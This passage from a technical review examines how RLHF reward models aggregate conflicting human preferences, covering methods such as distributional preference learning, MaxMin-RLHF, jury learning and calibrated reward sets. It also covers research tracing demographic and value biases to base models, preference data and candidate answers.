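Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse more generally how a single reward combines conflicting judgements. They define hidden context as anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that evaluators prefer it to another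 answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a reward model flexible enough to learn any set of scores.

The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

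Suppose 80% of students have high incomes and gain 1 unit of benefit from other advice but nothing from hearing about the grant. The remaining 20% gain 20 units from hearing about the grant and nothing from the other advice. Mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 4, and leaving it out gives 0.8. A model trained the standard way leaves it out, because 80% of choices favour the other advice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit achieved, which is 5 here.

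More data of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only people's choices can always rank options correctly by average benefit. Ratings carry some information about how strong preferences are, which may be one reason averaged ratings beat majority votes in the experiment by Ali and colleagues. But giving strong preferences more weight is not always an improvement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

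Evaluators can also manipulate a Borda count. Suppose 60% of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, A, C. If the 40% falsely put A last, B wins:

| Answer | Borda count with honest choices | Borda count if the 40% put A last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the voting rule, but their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range signals that people may disagree about the answer. The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores is explained by the answers rather than by hidden context.

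One test of the method used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which evaluators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation when the reward model was trained only on the helpfulness pairs, 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness pairs, and 53% when it was trained on both. The method therefore detected that the combined data mixed two standards, without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. A developer could use the same check before training to look for disagreement between groups, but a low figure would not show which groups disagreed or what they disagreed about.

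The test also shows that averaging can harm safety. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on harmlessness. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced the 25% figure to 20% or 13%, depending on the version of the method, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points.

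### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, change the objective itself. They prove that a language model trained on a single reward must fall short of the best model for a group, by an amount that grows as the group becomes smaller or its preferences more distinctive. They propose to learn a reward model for each group and then train one language model to maximise

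(the lowest average reward of any group) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The developer does not need to know the groups in advance. The algorithm starts with several reward models and assigns each evaluator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the evaluators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

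Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a single reward model on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%. Most of the drop occurred between the equal split and the two-to-one split, as the 60/40 example would suggest.

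They then trained language models on three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 judged how often each model's answers beat those of the model it started from. Averaged over the three pairs, the win rates were:

| Training | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

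Max-min had the highest win rate for both groups. It seems to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the fair comparison is with the single reward trained on equal groups, which it beat by 1.4 points for the first group and 4.3 for the second. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts and has a margin of error of about 14 points. Balancing the pool under a single reward raised the second group's win rate by 7.5 points, so these results support better recruitment at least as well as they support a new rule for combining judgements.

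In another experiment, which used film reviews, most of the simulated evaluators wanted positive reviews and the rest wanted short ones. A single reward produced long, positive reviews, while max-min produced short, positive ones. This improvement was possible only because a review can be both short and positive.

When they are not, max-min can only divide the answers between the groups. In the 60/40 example, if each group gains 1 unit from its preferred answer and nothing from the other, the model writes A and B half the time each, and it would do the same if B's supporters made up 1% of the population.

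Max-min also depends on comparing reward levels between groups, which preference pairs don't determine. If one group's reward model happened to score every answer 5 points lower, that group would always look worst off, and training would follow its preferences alone. A developer has to choose a common scale for the groups, and that choice partly determines which groups the method protects. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences with less computation, adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

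### Giving different users different rewards

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, avoid a compromise between groups by making the reward depend on the user. An encoder network reads a few of the user's past choices and summarises them as a set of numbers, z. The reward model then takes z as an extra input:

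P(A preferred to B, given z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together, so that z captures whatever helps to predict the user's other choices. Users don't have to state their age or politics. In the 60/40 example, a few earlier choices might show which group a user belongs to, and the language model could then give each group the answer it prefers. No other method can satisfy everyone in that example while giving each user a single answer.

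To test the idea, Poddar and colleagues built two artificial users from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on several qualities. One user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. With GPT-2 as the base model, a standard reward model predicted 50% of their choices and the new method predicted 75%. With Llama 2 7B, the figures were 47% and 76%.

The standard reward model was bound to score 50%, because the researchers had kept only the pairs on which the two users disagreed, and a model that ignores the user is right about exactly one of them on each pair. More usefully, a few survey answers (two to eight in the setting described) were enough to tell the users apart. With four artificial users, the method's accuracy was lower, at 61%, compared with 53% for the standard model. Real people differ in far more than four ways and are less consistent, though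 the method still beat the standard model when the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's survey answers.

Later methods try to make better use of limited information. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the user's profile less influence on the score when the evidence about that user is weak. *P-GenRM* (2026) needs three past choices from each user. It writes out an evaluation before scoring an answer, which makes it slower than an ordinary reward model.

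### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) present a method that lets the developer decide openly whose judgements count. They designed it for classifiers, such as those that detect toxic comments, but a developer could score chatbot answers the same way. A model learns to predict how each individual evaluator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain ethnic mix. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

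The method predicted individuals' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people that the dataset's own labels implied, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. This is good evidence that the choice of jury matters, at least for comments about which people often disagree, but it doesn't show whether the new verdicts were better.

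A jury doesn't automatically protect a minority. On a yes-or-no question, five supporters of B on a jury of twelve would lose, just as 40% of evaluators do under standard RLHF. Graded ratings give the minority more influence, because a few very strong objections can shift the average. The jury's main advantage is that its weighting is visible, and the system can calculate the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

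### A set of rewards that mirrors the disagreement

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward with a small set of weighted rewards. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weight of the rewards that favour the first answer equals the share of people who prefer it. For the 60/40 example, one reward that prefers A (weight 0.6) and one that prefers B (weight 0.4) would be enough. The error of a set is

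average over all pairs of (weight of rewards preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

A rule that always chose A would have an error of 0.4², or 0.16. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed grows only in proportion to 1 divided by the error the developer will accept, regardless of the number of people. In practice, they build a set by training one reward model, then training each new one on what the earlier ones failed to capture.

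The method doesn't need group labels or evaluator identities, but it can't identify the real groups. If people split evenly on two questions, the totals are the same whether the same half chose the first answer both times or the two splits were unrelated. A reward in the set therefore represents a possible viewpoint, which might not match any actual person's.

Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, three of which contained human judgements, with an average of about 3.5 to 7.6 evaluators per pair. Sets of two to four rewards generally had lower error on new prompts than any single rule that always picks one answer from each pair, even a perfect one. This is a fairly weak baseline, because such a rule can't express a 60/40 split, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model can, by predicting that A wins 60% of the time. The split usually disappears when RLHF trains a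 language model on that reward. Halpern and colleagues simulated this stage by using each reward to pick from 100 generated answers. The rewards ranked the answers differently, but the researchers did not train language models on them or ask people whether the chosen answers represented their views.

### Three kinds of pluralistic model

A developer with several rewards still has to decide what the user will see. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values and perspectives.

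An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. If asked whether a city should raise its minimum wage, such a model would set out the main positions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this without consulting several others. The danger is false balance, where a weakly supported view is presented as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that models at the time did this poorly.

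A steerably pluralistic model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a political philosophy. This suits a user who wants help writing a speech for one side. But the developer must decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as "conservative" can lead the model to give a stereotyped answer.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country where 80% of people oppose a drastic cut in immigration. Asked whether the country should make the cut, the model would say no 80% of the time and yes 20%. This is useful for simulating a survey but much less useful to someone seeking advice, who would get a view chosen at random. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them.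 And it is unclear which population a chatbot with users all over the world should match.

Different methods suit different kinds of pluralism, so a developer's promise of "pluralism" means little unless it specifies which kind. Poddar and colleagues' method steers a model towards a user, while Xiao and colleagues' repair preserves a distribution. Halpern and colleagues' set can support any of the three kinds, depending on whether the system shows all the resulting answers, picks one to suit the user or draws one at random.

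### Real and simulated disagreement

Many of these methods have only weak evidence that they work for real people:

| Method | What the developer needs to know | Source of disagreement in the language test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max-min (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Which choices came from the same person, and how many groups to look for | GPT-4 playing two kinds of user |
| Latent user type (Poddar and colleagues) | Several choices by each person, including each new user | Artificial users, each favouring one quality |
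| Distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Nothing about the evaluators | People following two different instructions |
| Jury learning (Gordon and colleagues) | Each evaluator's identity and group | People's ratings of toxic comments |
| Calibrated set (Halpern and colleagues) | Several evaluators' choices on the same pair | People's choices in three datasets, model scores in a fourth |

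Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests personalised training with real people, found that language models playing users could roughly reproduce the overall ranking of chatbots. But on individual judgements, the simulated users matched real people much less closely than those people matched their own earlier judgements. The simulated users were also far more like one another than real users were. A method that separates two distinct groups of GPT-4 personas may therefore work less well on real people.

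Suitable human data is scarce. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) built a benchmark from real people's choices in PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. It kept only users with at least five preference pairs, prompts on which tastes might reasonably differ, and pairs on which five language models acting as judges disagreed. This left 723 users from PRISM and only 131 of Chatbot Arena's 13,383. Half of those 131 had seven pairs or fewer, leaving little to learn from once some are set aside for testing.

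Even a large dataset may lack the necessary information. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that models can't learn certain preferences from data collected in existing ways, and offers a new human dataset to help address this. If no candidate answer expresses a group's view, neither a max-min objective nor a well-chosen jury can recover that view from the group's choices.

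Several of the methods learn groups from behaviour, which makes the need for group labels less of an obstacle. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 dissertation, reports that clusters learned from people's judgements predicted those judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups did. But a developer who never records demographics can't check whether the learned clusters serve women or religious minorities equally well.

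### Strategic evaluators, safety rules and the single answer

Rules that protect small groups also give evaluators a reason to form such a group or pretend to be one. Under max-min, a few coordinated evaluators who make unusual choices could get a separate reward model and then count as the worst-off group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that evaluators can act strategically once they understand the aggregation rule, so developers must account for manipulation when choosing sampling methods and incentives.

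Averaging evaluators' judgements does not protect a model from an evaluator who lies to steer it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that one such evaluator can do almost unlimited damage to a model trained with existing methods. It also proves that, without further assumptions, any method that removes the incentive to lie must sometimes produce a clearly worse model than honest feedback would allow.

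*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines random dictatorship, a rule that removes the incentive to lie. This rule follows the preference of one evaluator picked at random, so lying can only hurt the evaluator who is picked. But in the 60/40 example, it gives A only 60% of the time and satisfies 52% of users on average, compared with 60% for always giving A.

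Safety rules set another limit. If 5% of evaluators prefer an answer that explains how to poison someone, few people would want a model to reproduce that share, let alone protect those evaluators as a worst-off group. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* separates objectives that a developer may trade off from constraints that should stay fixed. As a partial alternative, Halpern and colleagues propose removing rewards that disagree with the population unusually often, and they prove that this need not increase the calibration error much. But the test measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful, so it could also remove the considered view of a small religious group. Someone still has to decide which views are dangerous and which are merely rare, and that decision can also have a viewpoint bias.

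Finally, some tasks allow only one answer. A moderation system must either remove a comment or leave it up, and a user may ask for a one-word reply. Personalisation can help with the reply but not with the comment, because everyone on the site sees the same result. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring opinion, although they acknowledge that neutral wording can also hide a bias. In the minimum-wage example, whether an evaluator counted a neutral answer as a win or a loss would depend on whether they wanted both sides or a recommendation.

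## Where the bias arises and whether it reaches the outputs

Recruiting different evaluators or combining their judgements differently can remove a bias only if the judgements caused it. A reward model's scores also depend on the language model it was built from and on the answers evaluators chose between, and a developer can replace every evaluator without changing either. A biased score affects users only if it changes what a language model writes, and for text there is less direct evidence for this last step than for the earlier ones.

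### Evidence that the feedback data is responsible

Kumar and colleagues compared the identity preferences of several language models before and after reward training. A language model without that training doesn't produce a reward score, so the team used a prompt to measure its preference. The prompt contained a question and two copies of the same answer, each with a different identity prefix, and ended with "the better response is Response". The team checked whether "1" or "2" was the more probable next word.

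Before training, each model had its own pattern of preferences, which held across the Reddit forums. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred the prefix "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the same Reddit votes, the models largely favoured the same prefixes, more clearly for gender than for race. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the feedback data rather than the base model (the language model on which a developer builds a reward model).

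The before-and-after comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two measurements differ. Without reward training, the models were much worse at picking the better of two answers, so some of their apparent preferences may only reflect how they complete an unfamiliar prompt. The team's results with other data are more convincing, because the same base models ranked the prefixes differently after training on Anthropic's data, and a tendency shared by all the base models can't explain that change.

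The base model still seems to affect the size of the bias, because the gender prefixes changed accuracy much more in some reward models than in others trained on the same legal-advice data. (The team tuned the learning rate separately for each model, which may account for some of this.)

The Reddit and Anthropic feedback data differ in who judged the answers, who wrote them and what the prompts were about. The experiment shows that changing all of these together changes the bias, but it can't show what would happen if a developer changed only the evaluators.

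### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, argue that the base model matters more than this suggests. They started from an odd result in the one-word test they had published in 2025. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference pairs, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

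To see whether this was a general pattern, the team tested ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. The candidate answers were nouns from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect what the words mean. The effect sizes were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43.

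A second dictionary covers moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. These results are harder to interpret because, for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the two families stayed the same when the question asked for the worst thing. A reward model that scores authority as good should rank words about it low in answer to that question, so some of the difference may be a preference for certain words regardless of the question.

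The ten public models differ in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues provide better evidence by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

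With a second dataset, the team varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and offsetting it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs. The choice of dataset mattered little. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with Llama persisted at 106,000 pairs.

The same split appeared in the base models' own word probabilities, before any reward training. It was there in the instruction-tuned versions that the team had used, and also in the plain pretrained versions. The team then asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, the implied reward is the log ratio of a word's probabilities under the two models. In practice, words that neither model would ever produce can dominate this ratio, so the team weighted it by the average probability:

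score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. Suppose a code fragment has probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁶. Its log ratio is 13.8, but its weighted score is only 0.000007. A word that rises from 10% to 60% has a log ratio of 1.8 and a weighted score of 0.63. By weighted score, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 vocabulary items and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

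### Whether the two studies measure the same bias

Kumar and colleagues found convergence with about 10,000 examples per forum, a tenth of what Christian and colleagues needed to offset the gap between Llama and Gemma. The amount of data therefore can't explain the teams' different conclusions.

A likelier explanation is how often the preference pairs bear on the bias. Votes on Reddit replies may reveal a lot about how people judge personal statements, which are common there. Few pairs in a general-purpose dataset depend on whether an answer values love or freedom. If no pair depends on it, training does little to change those scores, and the reward model keeps the base model's preference. The training method may matter too. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. This could preserve more of the base model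 than ordinary training would.

The two measures also differ in what counts as agreement. Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at which prefix won, while Christian and colleagues measured how far apart the rankings were. Two reward models could agree on every winner and still differ a good deal in how strongly they favor it. Neither team ran both tests on the same reward models, which would be the obvious way to settle this.

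If the explanation is right, new evaluators can correct a bias inherited from the base model only by judging enough pairs that involve it. For a subject that rarely comes up, choosing another base model could be easier. Neither experiment tested positions on contested policies such as the minimum wage, so the source of viewpoint bias on those questions is less clear. A preference for communion over agency could become a demographic bias, although it isn't one in itself. The dictionary builds on research into recommendation letters, whose writers described women as more communal and less agentic than men.

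### Answers too similar to reveal a preference

The answers shown to evaluators are another possible source of bias. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares the variety in people's preferences with the variety in chatbots' answers. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

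The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among four answers to each. Two answers took opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. A secular or self-expressive choice counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one as 0. Each person's score was the average of their choices, excluding any default answers.

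The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o placed each answer on the same scale. People's scores centred on "balanced" and spread in every direction within each country. The models' scores in English fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people's scores matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions. This skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

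Some of the spread in people's scores is due to chance. About 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person's score on one of them is probably based on about seven choices, while a model's score covers all the prompts. Chance would not explain why the models all score on the same side of the average person.

This similarity limits what evaluators can teach a model. When a model generated four answers to a prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

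The researchers also tested how this affects training, using prompts from PRISM. From each pair of answers, GPT-4o always picked the one closer to a chosen value, such as traditional values, so it acted like a pool of evaluators who all agreed. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices with several standard methods, including DPO. When the answers were PRISM's own, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more than the original Llama models did in only slightly more than half of comparisons. That rose to about 70% to 90% when the answers came from one model that had deliberately varied them.

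GPT-4o both labelled the pairs and graded the results, so the win rates may be too high, but it did the same in both conditions. The experiment suggests that even a pool of only religious traditionalists would barely change a model if every answer they saw was secular. It also casts some doubt on small agreement gaps measured on PRISM, since groups with different values may have had little to disagree about.

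The team used varied answers to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor can estimate how much members of a group disagree with each other, which isn't possible with PRISM's data.

### Tracing features from the preference pairs to the scores

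An auditor who finds a bias in a reward model still needs to find the pairs that taught it. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, do this with a regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and sexually explicit content. They then fitted

reward = constant for the prompt + sum of (β × 1 if the text has the feature, 0 if not) + error

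The coefficient β, called the feature imprint, is the number of points a feature adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same. The constant absorbs differences between prompts, which do not affect training.

They applied this to two small reward models from OpenAssistant, one trained on general question-answering and summarising data and the other on the same data plus Anthropic's. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that a harmless answer beats an otherwise similar harmful one would rise from 30% to 89%. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Because the second model differs mainly in its extra data, this is good evidence that the preference pairs changed the scores. An auditor could measure the imprints of dialect or stated identity in the same way.

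The second model still ranked 26% of the pairs differently from the evaluators. On these pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels usually matched the reward model's ranking. Its labels matched the evaluators' choices on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the evaluators, but on only 34% of those where both disagreed. Revel and colleagues attributed part of the reward model's disagreement with the evaluators to noise in the human judgements. That is plausible, but the model may also have learned the majority's preferences and applied them to pairs judged by evaluators who didn't share them. Anthropic's public data doesn't record who made each choice, so nobody can check whether the disagreements came mostly from one group of evaluators.

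SEAL needs a list of features in advance, and an auditor could easily leave out the one that matters. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds the features automatically. It converts both answers in a pair into numerical summaries of their meaning and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model reads examples of each feature and gives it a plain description, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for answer length.

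The method separates what a dataset could reveal from what evaluators preferred. In PRISM, many differences between answers concern style and whether the model engages with a question. In Community Alignment, the style is more uniform and the answers differ more in topic and values.

Evaluators' preferences also varied between datasets. On Reddit, answers offering anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won 10 points more often. Informal language added 7 points on Reddit, but evaluators in PRISM and in Anthropic's data penalized it. This fits the suspicion that the Reddit bonus for "I am a woman." is partly a bonus for any personal opening.

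In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the evaluators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to mark down environmental arguments even where they are relevant. That would be a viewpoint bias that few of the evaluators held, and even a pool of committed environmentalists might produce it. The request for answers with "diverse values", which was meant to make the answers less alike, may be responsible, since a model told to vary its values could well add a green option to a question about hotels.

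Most of these links are correlations, but Movva and colleagues tested one by changing the data. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request made an answer 31 percentage points less likely to win, often against an answer with unsafe content. The team reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed this most strongly and retrained a reward model. Changing this small set of labels raised the model's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and barely changed its other scores.

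The features recover only about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so they could miss a bias that contributes to the remaining third. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead compresses preference data into written principles that a person can read and check. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, whose principles missed the dislike of refusals in Chatbot Arena.

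Comparisons between datasets also need care because the users asked about different things, which may partly explain differences in what evaluators rewarded. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), sorted 41,787 examples from three of these datasets by the kind of claim the user made. Anthropic's data consisted mostly of factual claims, while Community Alignment had a larger share about morality, relationships and how users saw themselves.

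### Optimising images against a biased reward

A bias in the reward could in principle stay there and never affect what a model produces. *Bias at the End of the Score* tests this for images. An image generator turns random noise and a written prompt into a picture, and different noise gives a different picture. The researchers left the generator unchanged and adjusted the noise, step by step, to raise the picture's reward:

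best noise = the noise that maximises R(G(noise, prompt), prompt)

G is the generator and R is the reward model. Developers use this technique to improve picture quality, so ideally it would not change the person in the picture. The researchers ran it with three generators and several popular reward models.

One test used prompts that named the person's race and gender, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". PickScore is a reward model trained on the choices of people using a public web app. Optimising against it raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

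For another test, the prompts left race and gender out, as in "a photo of a doctor". The researchers first searched for noise that would make the generator draw, say, an Asian woman from this prompt, and then optimised. A classifier judged that most of the people who had not been White at the start had become White:

| Reward model | Non-White people classified as White after optimisation |
| --- | --- |
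| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White people almost always stayed White. Maximising ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women into men. When the researchers minimised the reward instead, people who were not White kept their race more often, which is strong evidence that the rewards were driving the change.

The percentages may overstate what ordinary users would see. The generators rarely drew a diverse set of people from neutral prompts, so the researchers had to search for starting noise that produced one. Almost any adjustment may push a picture that starts from such noise back towards the generator's default. The race classifier also used CLIP, the model from which the HPS and PickScore reward models were built, so it could share some of their errors.

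The evidence on occupational stereotypes comes from the reward models' scores, not from the optimised pictures. The models tended to give higher scores to the gender that dominates a job. But they preferred men in a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, while the opposite did not occur. The experiments do not show whether these preferences came from the evaluators, the pictures they compared or the base models.

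### Countries and dialects after text training

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was an early attempt to follow bias in text models through the stages of training. It tested nine published models based on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, at whatever stages the developers had released: after pretraining, after learning to imitate good answers, and after preference training. These models are now old, and only one of the four finished chatbots had learned from human preferences, while the other three had learned from GPT-4's judgements.

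One test used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to name the word. Before any further training, accuracy was about 5% for Llama and 8% for Mistral in all three. The imitation stage raised the Mistral models' accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model after the imitation stage | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
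| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

Performance improved for every dialect, but unequally, and the largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1. Part of this growth was unavoidable, because models that fail 92% of the time have little room to differ between dialects. Preference training widened the gap much less. Its only significant effect on these models was a further gain in American English for Zephyr, the chatbot built on Mistral SFT. Most of the inequality here arose before preference training, so better evaluators at that stage could not have prevented it.

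Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' survey answers with those of people in seven countries. After tuning, every model moved closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. The base Llama 2 matched Nigerians 2.5 points better than Americans, while its chat version matched Americans 3.5 points better. Untuned models tend to split their answers almost evenly whatever the question, so some of this shift may reflect a change in how the models handle multiple choice. More encouragingly, reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested, even though the developers had focused on English.

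The most relevant result for audits concerns Starling, a chatbot whose reward model was public. Ryan and colleagues used it to score 181 countries as answers to each of 554 opinion questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans.

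The chatbot trained on those rewards did not reproduce the ranking. Its preferences correlated poorly with the reward model's and closely with those of other models built on Mistral, including some never trained with that reward model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that few of the training prompts involved opinions about countries, so the biased scores seldom affected training.

This is a useful warning against assuming that every bias in a reward model carries over to the chatbot, but the test could have missed a small effect. The researchers ranked the chatbot's preferences by how predictable each country's sentence was, which depends partly on how common the country's name is. A more sensitive test would compare the chatbot with its earlier version, OpenChat, and check whether the countries that gained were the ones the reward model favoured.

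### How reward bias could pass into text

Researchers have shown, by changing the base model and the preference labels, that both can affect a text reward model's scores. Changing the evaluators can also change the outputs, as Ali and colleagues found when they trained on men's or women's ratings and Törnberg and colleagues found when they trained on simulated partisan users. Those experiments used DPO, so they can't show whether auditing reward scores would have predicted the result.

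That prediction is mostly an inference in the text audits. Kumar and colleagues say that a biased reward could lead to discriminatory outputs, but they trained no language model on their rewards. Christian and colleagues go further and say that the differences in reward scores are visible in the finished models' behaviour, but their evidence comes from the reward scores themselves. For the Gemma-based reward models, communion words filled an average of five of the top ten places and agency words none, while for the Llama-based ones the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

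In theory, even a small bias could matter, because RLHF magnifies differences in reward when β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is low. Suppose a language model built on Llama is twice as likely to praise freedom as love, and a reward model built on Llama scores freedom 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, RLHF raises those odds from 2:1 to about 15:1. The base model's preference counts twice, once in the language model and once in the reward, and the penalty does not correct this.

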